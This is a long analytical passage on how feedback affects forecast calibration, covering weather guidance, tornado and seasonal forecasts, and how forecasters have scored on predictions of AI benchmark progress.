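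Whether human forecasters add more in unusual weather depends on what counts as unusual. In the 2003 study by Baars and colleagues, the averaged MOS forecasts still beat the human forecasts on days when the temperature changed by 10°F or more from the day before. In the year-long study, human forecasters did best relative to MOS on the first day and when temperatures were far from normal for the season. A cold front can bring a large change that is routine for a model to predict. Temperatures far from normal are harder for MOS to predict because its equations fit most past cases and tend to pull forecasts back towards ordinary values.

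Forecasters also seemed to do better than early MOS on low cloud at airports. Snellman (1977), in *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance*, reports that MOS correctly forecast 11% of the occasions when the cloud base was below 1,000 feet, while forecasters in the western United States correctly forecast 28%. The two were about equal on the Weather Service's official score. Snellman thought the score was flawed, much as Gilbert had thought Finley's percentage was. But forecasters can raise their hit rate just by forecasting low cloud more often, so these figures alone do not show that they were better than MOS.

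### Snellman's warning

Snellman, the chief of scientific services in the Weather Service's western region, worried that forecasters were giving up their role in forecasting. He wrote that many came in, accepted the guidance, put it into words and went home without using their knowledge of meteorology. He called this "meteorological cancer" because he thought it was spreading slowly.

He put some of the blame on incentives. Forecasters who departed from the guidance usually got criticism when they were wrong but seldom got praise when they were right. If the criticism hurts four times as much as the praise pleases, a forecaster has reason to depart from the guidance only when at least 80% sure of being right, so many useful corrections never reach the public.

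Snellman's evidence of decline was weak. The accuracy of forecasts for Chicago had fallen slightly over six years and then recovered over two. He acknowledged that he would need more information to be confident of the cause.

His remedy began in December 1975, when the western region started calculating how much each office's rain probabilities improved on the Brier score of MOS, ranking the offices and sending them the results every week. Using MOS as the reference made it fair to compare offices in wet and dry places. Snellman reports that the offices issued the region's best rain probabilities yet that winter, and that in the second and third forecast periods they beat the guidance by more than in any earlier year.

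The forecasters had probably been capable of better forecasts than they were making. But the programme gave them feedback, a competition and their managers' attention together, and Snellman described only one winter. Top-ranked San Francisco also had constant access to satellite film loops, which he thought explained some of its success. Ranking offices can also discourage honest forecasts, even when the underlying score is proper, because an office in the middle of the table may gain more from a few bold forecasts.

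Final forecasts have generally improved, though Snellman expected them to suffer if people lost their role in making them. By 2004, forecasts of the next day's maximum temperature were as accurate as same-day forecasts had been 20 years earlier. At the Weather Prediction Center, the forecasters' advantage over the European model in predicting rainfall nearly doubled in the five years to 2012. Novak and colleagues think the forecasters may have learned when to depart from the model, and also credit their practice of starting from the best guidance and changing it only when confidence is high.

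These improvements don't show whether forecasters have kept the skill to forecast without guidance, because better models could improve the final forecast even while the forecasters' own ability declined. Repeating the Great Falls and Seattle experiment today, with forecasts made before and after seeing the guidance, would test this directly. The experiment could also compare newer and older forecasters to see whether those who trained with less guidance do better without it.

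### Machine-learned models and the forecaster's job

Meteorologists now also use models that learn from past weather instead of calculating from physical equations. Researchers give a neural network decades of past atmospheric states and adjust it to reduce its errors in predicting the state a few hours later. To forecast several days ahead, they feed each prediction back in as the next starting point. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put such a model into operation alongside its physical model in February 2025, and added an ensemble version in July. The developers trained the ensemble version with a proper scoring rule closely related to the Brier score, which applies the incentive Brier wanted for forecasters to the training of a model.

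Kirstine Dale, the chief AI officer at the UK's weather service, the Met Office, told Tech Monitor that machine-learned models run tens of thousands of times faster than conventional ones. The main doubt is about extreme weather. According to AI Magazine (2026), these models may struggle with "grey swan" events, such as floods or heatwaves that are physically possible but rare or absent in the training data. Dale argues that this is why physics still matters.

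That is a better argument for keeping physical models than for keeping human forecasters. A forecaster's experience is also limited to past cases, so it doesn't include unprecedented storms either. People can help by using physics to work out why a model might be wrong, but they will have had little feedback on whether their reasoning works in such cases.

The Met Office says its meteorologists still do several jobs.Rather than leaving the forecast to the models alone, a group of experienced forecasters in its Expert Weather Hub advises on how to change model output and refine the forecasts. Others work with air traffic controllers, the highways agency and the armed forces. People have also drafted nearly 300 regular text products, including the shipping forecast, but Bell reports in *The Met Office just taught AI to watch weather data* that the office has been testing AI systems for this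 writing.

Ramsdale, in *Towards a Future Forecast Process*, expects meteorologists to spend less time producing routine forecasts and more time on particular hazards that a computer picks out. Researchers are training a system to pick out these hazards, using an archive of past severe weather warnings. Those warnings record what earlier meteorologists thought dangerous, so the system could learn their blind spots as well as their judgment.

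An objection that Snellman raised in 1977 also applies to the plan. He doubted that forecasters who accept guidance until a critical situation arises could then perform well, and compared them to athletes who never practise but have to play when the game is at stake. Concentrating on hazards gives people the work where they may add most, but takes away the routine forecasts that give them the most feedback. Simulated cases might replace some of that practice.

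Advising users is easier to defend as a human job, because its value doesn't depend on forecasting more accurately than the model. An airport manager may need to know which of several possible storms would close a runway, and when to call in extra staff. The Met Office meteorologist Aidan McGivern told BBC News in *Could AI cost me my job as a weather forecaster* that people want presenters they trust. These accounts come largely from an employer and its staff, and none of them measures how much a person's advice improves users' decisions.

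### Where the feedback goes

Feedback on weather forecasts reaches the models as well as the people. Data assimilation corrects a model's picture of the atmosphere within hours. At the Weather Prediction Center, a computer also kept a running estimate of each temperature model's usual error at every grid point:

new estimate = 98% × old estimate + 2% × latest error

The computer subtracted the new estimate from the next forecast. If the old estimate was zero and a forecast turned out 10°F too warm, the next correction was only 0.2°F. An error lost half its influence after about 34 updates. If errors are independent from one update to the next and typically about 4°F, chance moves the estimate by about 0.4°F. A single outcome had little effect on the correction because programmers had fixed its weight in advance.

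Other corrections are slower and need people. The automatic rainfall forecast that matched the center's forecasters had nine adjustable bias settings, which its developers revised about every six weeks after checking past results. Meteorologists refit MOS equations when they have a new model and enough cases. The Weather Service has compared its offices' forecasts with the guidance since 1966, so its staff can see where each needs improvement.

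Feedback may therefore be essential to keeping rain forecasts well calibrated, even if individual forecasters learn little from it. A new forecaster who starts from MOS benefits from thousands of outcomes they never saw. If so, the psychologists' usual account, in which a person makes forecasts and learns from the results, would describe only a small part of the process.

Local forecasters gave useful probabilities in 1966, before they had graded guidance for the first period, and the Seattle forecasters beat the guidance in 1973. Good guidance doesn't guarantee a good public forecast, as the Weather Channel's 20% forecasts showed.

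A weather office can also teach its forecasters what it has learned from past errors, without having a computer make the corrections. Forecasters at the Mount Washington Observatory use several versions of MOS for the summits of the White Mountains, and need to know when to trust each. The observatory's study identified which weather situations were common on the days when MOS had its largest errors. The results are meant to guide new forecasters and replace some of the years of experience they would otherwise need.

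## Tornadoes and seasonal outlooks, where outcomes are few or slow

Correcting for past errors requires many past cases, whether a computer or a forecaster does it. A US forecast office records hundreds of wet and dry periods a year but may go several years without a destructive tornado. Meteorologists who forecast seasonal temperatures can wait more than a year for a single result. If frequent, prompt outcomes are the main reason for good calibration, tornado and seasonal forecasts should be much worse calibrated than rain forecasts.

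### Tornado watches

The Storm Prediction Center in Oklahoma issues a watch when conditions over an area favour tornadoes or other severe storms. Vescio and Thompson were the only two forecasters in the experiment they report in *Subjective Tornado Probability Forecasts in Severe Weather Watches*. Before issuing each of 166 watches in 1997 and 1998, they wrote down the chance of at least one tornado in the area, choosing from 1%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%.

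Their forecasts were well calibrated. Tornadoes followed 47% of the 68 forecasts that gave a 50% chance, and the reliability term over all the forecasts was 0.004. With 166 forecasts in six groups, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get about the same figure by chance alone, so the sample shows no sign of miscalibration.

The Brier score was 0.19. Tornadoes occurred in 63 of the 166 watch areas, a base rate of 38%, and always forecasting that rate would have scored about 0.235. The two forecasters' skill was therefore

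(0.235 − 0.19) / 0.235 = 19%

Part of this skill came from the type of watch. Tornadoes occurred in about half of the areas under a tornado watch and in 19% of those under a severe thunderstorm watch. Forecasting just those two frequencies, according to the type of watch, would have given a skill of about 8%, so the forecasters could also tell which watches of the same type were more likely to have tornadoes.

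Tornadoes are rare at any one place, but not across a whole watch area. The typical watch covered 25,000 square miles, about the size of West Virginia, on a day forecasters had already judged dangerous. The center issues several hundred watches a year, so Vescio and Thompson had probably seen many outcomes of almost exactly the kind of event they were forecasting.

The forecasters did much worse on intensity. For each watch, they also classified the strongest tornado they expected as weak, strong or violent. They chose "strong" for 52 watches, but only 8 of those areas had a strong tornado, and 21 had no tornado. Over the two years, strong tornadoes occurred in 10 of the 166 areas.

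The scarcity of strong tornadoes may not be the only reason for this overforecasting, because the format of the forecast also changed. The forecasters had to name a category and could not give it a probability. Strong tornadoes occurred in 15% of the areas where they expected one and in less than 2% of the others, so they could recognise the more dangerous situations. Vescio and Thompson mention the small sample and the limited understanding of how storms produce tornadoes. The intensity scale also rates tornadoes by the damage they cause. A powerful tornado that crosses empty fields counts as weak, so some of the forecasts that they scored as wrong may have been right.

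### Stating the chance of a rare event

Murphy (1991), in *Probabilities, odds, and forecasts of rare events*, argued that yes-or-no forecasts of rare and severe events serve neither forecasters nor the public well. A forecaster who thinks a strong tornado has a 15% chance must either leave it out of the forecast or predict something they don't expect to happen. Because a missed tornado does far more harm than a false alarm, the forecaster has good reason to predict it. A probability forecast removes that reason, since the forecaster can report the 15% and let users decide what to do.

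The probability of a rare event seldom gets high, so users may ignore it. Murphy suggested also telling them how the forecast compares with the usual risk. One way is to give the relative odds. If *p* is the forecast probability and *c* is the base rate,

relative odds = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] / [*c* / (1 − *c*)]

Suppose a town usually has a 0.5% chance of a tornado nearby on a spring day, and today's forecast is 10%. The relative odds are 22, which shows clearly that the day is unusual. But someone who saw only the 22 might not realise that there will probably be no tornado, so Murphy proposed relative odds as a supplement to the probability.

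### Eight years of daily outlooks

The Storm Prediction Center now publishes daily maps of the chance of a tornado within 25 miles of any point, with contour lines at seven values from 2% to 60%. Herman, Nielsen and Schumacher, in *Probabilistic Verification of Storm Prediction Center Convective Outlooks*, scored 2,922 of these outlooks, one for each day from 2009 to 2016. The outlooks' skill over the base rate for the place and time of year was about 5%.

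Rare events keep the skill score low even when the forecasts are useful, so that figure looks poor beside the National Weather Service's 36% to 47% for next-day rain. Suppose tornadoes occur near 100 of the 10,000 points on a map. A forecaster gives 500 of the points a 10% chance and the other 9,500 about 0.5%, and tornadoes occur near 50 points in each group. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and a tornado is 19 times as likely near a 10% point as near a 0.5% point, but the skill is only 4%.

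The real outlooks underforecast tornadoes, which occurred more than 10% of the time where forecasters gave a 5% chance. Some of this gap depends on how one reads the map. Herman and colleagues treated every point between the 5% and 10% lines as a 5% forecast, though a reader might reasonably take a point beside the 10% line to mean nearly 10%. When they filled in the values between the lines, skill rose to 6% and the forecasts were better calibrated, though high probabilities were still slightly too low and low ones slightly too high.

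Fear of missing a tornado should have pushed the probabilities up, so it does not seem to have strongly influenced these forecasts. This fits Murphy's argument that forecasters have no reason to exaggerate a rare event once they can state its probability, although nobody compared the same forecasters with and without probabilities.

For significant tornadoes, those rated 2 or higher on the 0-to-5 EF damage scale, forecasters could draw only one line, at 10%, so each forecast implied either 10% or zero. Skill was about 3%. The center's maps now show intensity separately from occurrence. According to the Oklahoma Mesonet's *Day 1 Tornado Outlook*, hatching shows how strong any tornadoes could be. One grade of hatching means "some potential" for significant tornadoes, which nobody can score as a probability.

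Herman and colleagues found no clear trend in skill over the eight years. The forecasters had prompt feedback, because most tornado reports arrive within a day or so. Jahn describes a 2023 trial of new forecasting tools in which participants rated each tornado probability map from 1 to 10 the day after the event.

This counts against the idea that feedback keeps building skill year after year. It fits better with the laboratory experiments, in which people made most of their gains early. But the evidence is limited. Skill was generally higher in years with many tornadoes, and highest in 2011, so differences between years could hide a small improvement. Herman and colleagues also tracked changes in skill rather than in calibration.

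Hitchens and Brooks (2014) found that the center's outlooks for severe weather of all kinds had improved continually in an earlier period, from 1999 to 2011. They scored the outlooks' risk areas without using the probabilities, so the two results are not directly comparable. But forecasters received prompt reports in both periods, so feedback alone doesn't explain why skill rose only in the earlier one. Better computer models or better knowledge of storms could have caused that rise.

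Skill at forecasting tornadoes peaked in spring and again in November, and was lowest in August. Severe weather is most common in late spring and early summer, so skill did not simply follow the number of recent outcomes. Herman and colleagues suggest that a larger share of cold-season storms come from large weather systems, which are easier to predict. This supports the explanation that rain forecasters do well partly because of the task itself.

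### Tornado warnings

Local offices issue a tornado warning when radar or a spotter indicates that a tornado has formed or soon will. They issue about 2,900 a year, according to NOAA's *Severe weather warnings tornadoes*. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service*, count about 1,400 tornadoes a year and 122 offices. An average office therefore has about 24 warnings and 11 or 12 tornadoes a year, divided among its forecasters. Only 44 tornadoes a year nationwide reach EF3, which means gusts of at least 136 mph on the scale in the Congressional Research Service's *Tornadoes*. An average office has about one of these every three years.

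The Weather Service aims to detect at least 72% of tornadoes, keep false alarms to at most 71% of warnings, and give an average of 13 minutes' notice. Bewley and colleagues found that it met the false alarm goal in 9 of 12 years from 2011 but consistently missed the other two goals. Its false alarm ratio is close to Finley's 72% in 1884, though a warning today covers a much smaller area and a shorter time.

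Brooks and Correia's *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* examines warnings from 1986 onward. In 1986, forecasters warned of 26% of tornadoes before they began. That share reached 70% in 2011 but was down to 50% in 2016. To find out whether forecasters had become worse at recognising tornadoes, Brooks and Correia used signal detection theory, which separately measures how well people distinguish two kinds of case and how much evidence they require before acting.

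Suppose that the evidence for a tornado follows one bell curve among storms that produce tornadoes and another, with a lower average, among storms that don't. Let *d* be the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The forecaster issues a warning when the evidence is more than *t* standard deviations above the average for storms without tornadoes. Then

share of tornadoes with a warning = Φ(*d* − *t*)

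share of other storms with a warning = Φ(−*t*)

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a bell curve below the point *z* standard deviations above its average. Better radar or science increases *d*, while deciding to warn less readily changes only *t*.

Brooks and Correia assumed that a tenth of the storms forecasters consider are tornadic, and estimated that *d* was between 1 and 1.35 in the years just before 2012. If *d* stays at 1.35, meaning the forecaster's ability to recognise tornadoes doesn't change, raising *t* from 0.83 to 1.35 lowers detection from 70% to 50% of tornadoes and false alarms from 72% to 61% of warnings.

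They concluded that much the same thing happened in 2012. The deadly tornadoes of spring 2011, particularly the one in Joplin, Missouri, had led to calls for fewer false alarms. Forecasters then demanded more evidence before warning and shortened their usual warning from 45 minutes to 30. *d* hardly changed, though it had increased in the early 1990s, most likely because of a new radar network.

Forecasters across the country therefore changed their threshold within about a year under outside pressure, but to get much better at recognising tornadoes they probably needed new equipment. Similarly, people in the laboratory experiments on calibration quickly learned to adjust their numbers, but this did not teach them more about the subject.

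Warnings can be good even when outcomes are scarce. For many years after 2000, forecasters gave advance warning of about 90% of tornadoes rated 3 on the damage scale, compared with 60% to 70% of the weakest ones, even though the weak tornadoes gave them far more feedback. The stronger ones presumably come from storms that look more distinctive on radar, which would make them easier to recognise.

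Tornado warnings do not give people much more advance notice than they used to. The National Weather Service's *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget* (2006) gives an average of 13 minutes for 2003 and sets a goal of 15 minutes from 2008. The goal is now 13 minutes, even though the agency's current way of calculating the average produces higher figures. For example, forecasters issued a warning for a tornado near Dallas in December 2022 seven minutes after it touched down. The official method counts this as 2.65 minutes of advance notice because it averages over every minute that the tornado was on the ground.

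### Tornadoes that nobody reports

Weather offices check their warnings against spotters' reports and damage surveys. Herman and colleagues point out that tornadoes can go unreported at night, in forests and in places where few people live. As in Finley's day, some warnings recorded as false alarms may therefore have been correct.

Missing reports can also spoil good calibration. Suppose spotters miss one tornado in five. A forecaster whose 10% forecasts are exactly right will see tornadoes recorded after only 8% of them, and may lower later forecasts to match. More feedback of this kind would make the forecaster more confident in the wrong number.

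In Canada, a university research group called the Northern Tornadoes Project scores the government's tornado warnings. Its *2025 Tornado Warning Performance Assessment* (2025) reports that the overall score rose from 33.3% for 2019–21 to 60.7% for 2023–24. Outside scoring may have contributed to the rise, but there is no comparison group. The project also combined 2023 and 2024 because 2023 had too few significant tornadoes for a separate report card.

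### Seasonal outlooks

Thermometers and rain gauges record the outcome of every seasonal forecast, but forecasters have to wait for it. Each month the US Climate Prediction Center forecasts average temperature and total precipitation for a series of three-month seasons. It gives the chance that a season's temperature will fall in the coldest, middle or warmest third of past values, and does the same for precipitation. The most distant season begins more than 12 months after the forecast, so forecasters wait over 15 months for the result.

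*Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98* (Wilks, 2000) scored four years of these outlooks for 102 areas of the United States. One month's maps gave 2,856 probabilities for cool or dry conditions alone, but these were far from independent. A map typically had three or fewer major features, and neighbouring seasons shared two of their three months, so four years contained only 16 separate seasons.

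The outlooks were badly biased towards cool and dry conditions. For the season starting two weeks after the forecast, the forecasters gave warm conditions an average chance of 35%, but 49% of the outcomes were warm. They gave cool conditions 32%, and 25% were cool. Their base rate was out of date, because they had defined "warm" and "cool" by the climate of 1961–90 and the late 1990s were warmer and wetter.

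A rain forecaster could notice a 14-point bias within a couple of months, but a seasonal forecaster might need several years, and by then the climate may have changed again.

Apart from this bias, the temperature outlooks were informative. When the forecasters raised their probability of a warm season by 10 points, warm seasons were about 18 points more frequent. The forecasters were therefore underconfident, whereas psychologists usually find that people are overconfident. But the bias kept their skill scores very low, so the scores alone didn't reflect how much the forecasters knew.

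Much of that knowledge concerned El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that lasts for months and shifts weather patterns over North America. The forecasters were generally most confident when the Pacific was warm, and most of their success in forecasting precipitation came from those periods. When the Pacific was unusually cool, areas with a higher forecast chance of a wet season tended to be wet less often than areas with a lower one. Four years include very few warm or cool episodes, so chance could explain much of this difference.

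Wilks also worked out how to correct the probabilities afterwards:

corrected probability = *a* × (forecast − average forecast) + observed frequency

For warm seasons starting two weeks ahead, the best value of *a* was 2.1. A forecast of 45% would become 2.1 × (45 − 35) + 49 = 70%. Wilks fitted the correction to the same four years he tested it on, so it would perform worse on new forecasts. It would also soon be out of date, because the center had already begun to allow for the changing climate.

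Slow feedback had not prevented good calibration before. Murphy and a colleague had found that the center's previous outlooks, issued from 1982 to 1994, were reliable. Those forecasters stayed closer to the base rate and forecast only the coming month and season. If the base rate was correct, staying close to it could have kept them well calibrated even if they had learned little from outcomes.

### Substitutes for outcomes

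Forecasters can learn about a rare event by breaking it into parts, some of which are common. Most strong tornadoes come from rotating thunderstorms, so in simplified form

chance of a tornado = chance of a thunderstorm × chance that it rotates × chance that a rotating storm produces a tornado

If these are 60%, 20% and 15%, the chance of a tornado is 1.8%. Forecasters can check the chance of thunderstorms against thousands of days without tornadoes. Physical theory helps them estimate the chance of rotation. Vescio and Thompson write that forecasters can readily recognise conditions that favour rotating storms from the instability of the air and the change of wind with height.

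Computer models predict these conditions directly, so they don't have to simulate a tornado to be useful. Malloy and Tippett tested forecasts of tornado outbreaks up to two weeks ahead, using a global model's predictions of thunderstorm rain, instability and the wind's tendency to make storms rotate. Theory has limits, though, and Herman and colleagues found that the daily tornado outlooks did worse than forecasting the base rate when the wind changed very little with height, and also when it changed a great deal but the air was only slightly unstable.

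The last factor, the chance that a threatening storm produces a tornado, must still be estimated from tornado records, and forecasters can misjudge it badly. Nowicki, Klockow and colleagues, in *How Forecasters Anticipate Nocturnal, Cool-Season Southeastern Tornado Events*, asked 26 forecasters how likely a tornado was when a given measurement fell in a certain range. For one range of cloud-base heights, the forecasters' average answer was 41%, while a statistical model fitted to nine years of storms gave 2%. For one value of a combined tornado index, they said 58% and the model gave 19%.

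The forecasters ranked the six measurements in nearly the right order of importance. Their experience had no detectable effect on their answers. They may have imagined a storm that already looked dangerous, whereas the model included every storm with lightning. That mismatch would exaggerate their error. After seeing an example of the model's output, they rated it less useful than they had expected, and calibration feedback can't help forecasters who don't believe it.

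The statistical model's advantage was that it pooled data from many storms. No forecaster remembers every storm with a certain cloud base, especially the many that produced no tornado, but a computer can count them across a region. Herman and colleagues estimated base rates in a similar way. They spread each tornado report from a 30-year record over nearby dates and places, so that even a county with no recorded tornado had a sensible estimate of risk. But pooling can hide differences between places. In Wilks's results, precipitation outlooks were useful in the South and Northwest but poor in the Northeast and north-central states.

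Forecasters can also use a model from the National Severe Storms Laboratory (NSSL) that repeatedly simulates storms in progress to show where they may become dangerous. NSSL's *2025 In a Flash* (2025) says that forecasters used it in March 2025 to alert emergency services in Carter County, Missouri, more than two hours before an EF3 tornado. The model's developers chose to report this success, and a single success doesn't show how often the model raises false alarms.

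Meteorologists can test seasonal forecasts without waiting decades for outcomes. They start a present-day model from the conditions recorded before each of the past 30 or so winters and compare the results with what followed. But the developers already know how those winters turned out, so they may tune the model to fit them. Those winters also reflect an earlier climate, so a forecaster in 1995 who had tested a method on every winter from 1961 to 1990 could still have expected too few warm seasons.

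## How forecasts of AI progress have scored

Forecasters of AI progress usually wait at least several months for an outcome, so their feedback is more like a seasonal forecaster's than a rain forecaster's. Most of the scored forecasts concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that researchers use to test AI systems. The usual question is how high the best system will score by a certain date.

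Forecasters answer with a best guess, normally a median, and many also give a range, as the Denver forecasters did for temperature. The two have to be checked separately. Over many questions, about half the outcomes should fall above the median, and 80% ranges should contain about 80% of them. A forecaster can be well calibrated whether the guesses are close or far off, as long as the width of the ranges matches the size of the errors.

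### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes a contest that Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley opened in August 2021. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave probability distributions for the best score on each of four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each question had $5,000 in prizes, and such platforms typically pay by a proper scoring rule. The forecasters would see results every summer, but on only four questions at a time.

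One benchmark, MATH, consists of competition mathematics problems, on which the best system scored 6.9% in 2021. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level, they predicted 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. They had given scores that high a very low probability on both benchmarks. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than they expected, but progress was slower than expected on the fourth benchmark, which tests whether a vision system still works on images altered to fool it.

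The MATH error was so large partly because of timing. A model called Minerva raised the best score from about 7% to 50%, and its developers published the result on the day the question closed. If they had published it a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high.

That excuses the best guess more than the range. Few people had yet tried the benchmark, so forecasters had reason to allow for a jump. One reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out a precedent in LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, where the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

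Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution could be, which may have made some ranges too narrow. But Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, thought the MATH result would very probably have exceeded his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid a forecasting group, Samotsvety, for a MATH forecast without this limit. The group had put a score of 50.3% at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026, four years after the result.

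An analysis cited by Open Philanthropy (2023) found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected AI to progress faster than it did. It was published in July 2021, a month before the contest opened, and covered 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts.

*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the Hypermind forecasters had a year of feedback, but the June 2023 MMLU result again fell far outside their distribution. Steinhardt had warned them the previous summer that their median of 72.5% looked too low, because combining two existing advances would already give about 74%. The forecasters did better on MATH, where the best score of 69.6% fell within the fairly narrow range they had predicted.

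Three of the six Hypermind results discussed in the two posts were therefore far out in the tails of the forecasts. If all three were outside 90% ranges, a calibrated forecaster would do that badly on six independent questions less than 2% of the time. But the same few language models set the records on both MATH and MMLU, so the questions were not independent, and the evidence of overconfidence is weaker than it would be if they were.

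Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for 2023 and did well. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. He judged that Metaculus's similar forecast did slightly better. He had published his reasons, and most of them proved correct. He expected larger models to produce most of the gain on MMLU, and they did, although he had forgotten that developers would train those models on more data. A year earlier he had thought even Hypermind's MATH forecasts too aggressive, so he had apparently learned from one round of results. He notes that two questions are a very small sample.

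### Specialists and superforecasters

In 2022 Steinhardt thought the typical machine-learning researcher would have underestimated progress even more than the contest's forecasters did. But in 2023 he concluded that AI specialists had done better than superforecasters, who are selected for their exceptional records in scored tournaments on world events.

This doesn't show that researchers had learned from their mistakes, because Steinhardt's earlier impression came largely from informal conversations, while the later forecasts were formal predictions by other people with some money at stake. He suspects effort and self-selection account for much of the difference. Some specialists also have inside information. One person who entered both the contest and a later tournament reported skipping the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's result months before the public did.

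The later forecasts came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts gave forecasts between June and October 2022 on a range of threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute's summary, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that occurred:

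| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions. The experts had expected AI to win an Olympiad gold medal in 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

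Four outcomes are not much to judge by. If they were independent, the experts' forecasts would imply a chance of about 1 in 500 that all four would happen, and the superforecasters' would imply 1 in 32,000. But all four depend on progress in language models. If they always happened together or not at all, the chance could be as high as 8.6% under the experts' forecasts, but only 2.3% under the superforecasters'.

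Both groups expected too much from machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply too cautious about technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. These rules serve as a reference forecast, as the base rate does for rain. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still did not beat extending the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit simple rules.

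The participants gave all their forecasts within five months, so the tournament cannot show whether seeing their scores would have improved their forecasts. But they did react to news. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the top score on the MATH benchmark in 2024 was 55%, hardly more than Minerva scored in the summer of 2022, during the tournament. They gave much higher forecasts in the final round.

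### Close guesses for 2025

In a survey about 2025, the median forecasts came much closer to the results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people, whom the AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Most had some experience in AI, generally five years or less. They expected rapid progress, and half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

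| Question | Level when the survey began or soon after | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repairs | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
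| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 58% |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. The largest error was on revenue. Many respondents assumed it would double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. They also started from an out-of-date figure, but Epoch AI calculates that even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19 billion.

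The ranges were well calibrated as a group. Across all seven rows, 702 of 906 ranges (77%) contained the outcome, against the intended 80%. The share was 81% for the benchmarks and 65% for revenue and public opinion. Psychologists usually find much more overconfidence than this.

But the 906 ranges cover only seven outcomes, so they provide far less evidence than if each had covered a different outcome. One more surprise like the revenue figure would have noticeably lowered the total. Fewer than 40% of those who answered each question gave a usable range, and they may have been the more careful ones. Epoch AI also revised the OSWorld outcome upwards after publication, which could change that row.

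The respondents did less well at forecasting yes-or-no events. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' danger in four areas. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised its ratings in all three and dropped the fourth area, persuasion, from its system. The three forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% each time. Three questions are too few to prove anything about calibration, and the outcomes depended on how the company chose to rate its own products.

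The survey's good results may partly reflect who signed up, since people who expect fast progress will score well in a year of fast progress. But respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored no better than those who expected them later. The errors also went in both directions, which would be unlikely if optimism alone explained the results.

This was the survey's first year, so respondents had no earlier scores to learn from. While the survey was open, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25%. Forecasts made before the announcement turned out too low, and those made after it were slightly too high. The AI Digest has run another survey for 2026, but the two sets of scores can't be compared until the year ends.

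### The expert panel and Todd's scorecard

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a better way to study learning. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the general public, and many people answer more than once.

The writer Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that he predicted a best FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic about progress than most of the panel, but the best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

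His guess for the end of 2026 was lower than the AI Digest respondents' median of 40% for the end of 2025. It was therefore possible to forecast FrontierMath at the time, and the two groups' opposite results show how much a group's record can depend on who is in it.

Todd gives two reasons for his error. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He had also treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as more like a rise from 10% to 12%, when it should have led him to expect a later rise from 10% to 20%, which is also a doubling. Scores can't keep doubling as they approach 100%, but expecting them to double would have helped him when they were low.

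Todd's ranges did better than this one guess suggests, with three of five outcomes falling inside them. In the other two cases, progress was much faster than he forecast. If the ranges were meant to hold 80% of outcomes, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would capture three or fewer of five about a quarter of the time. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025, and he may be right, but five questions are too few to show it.

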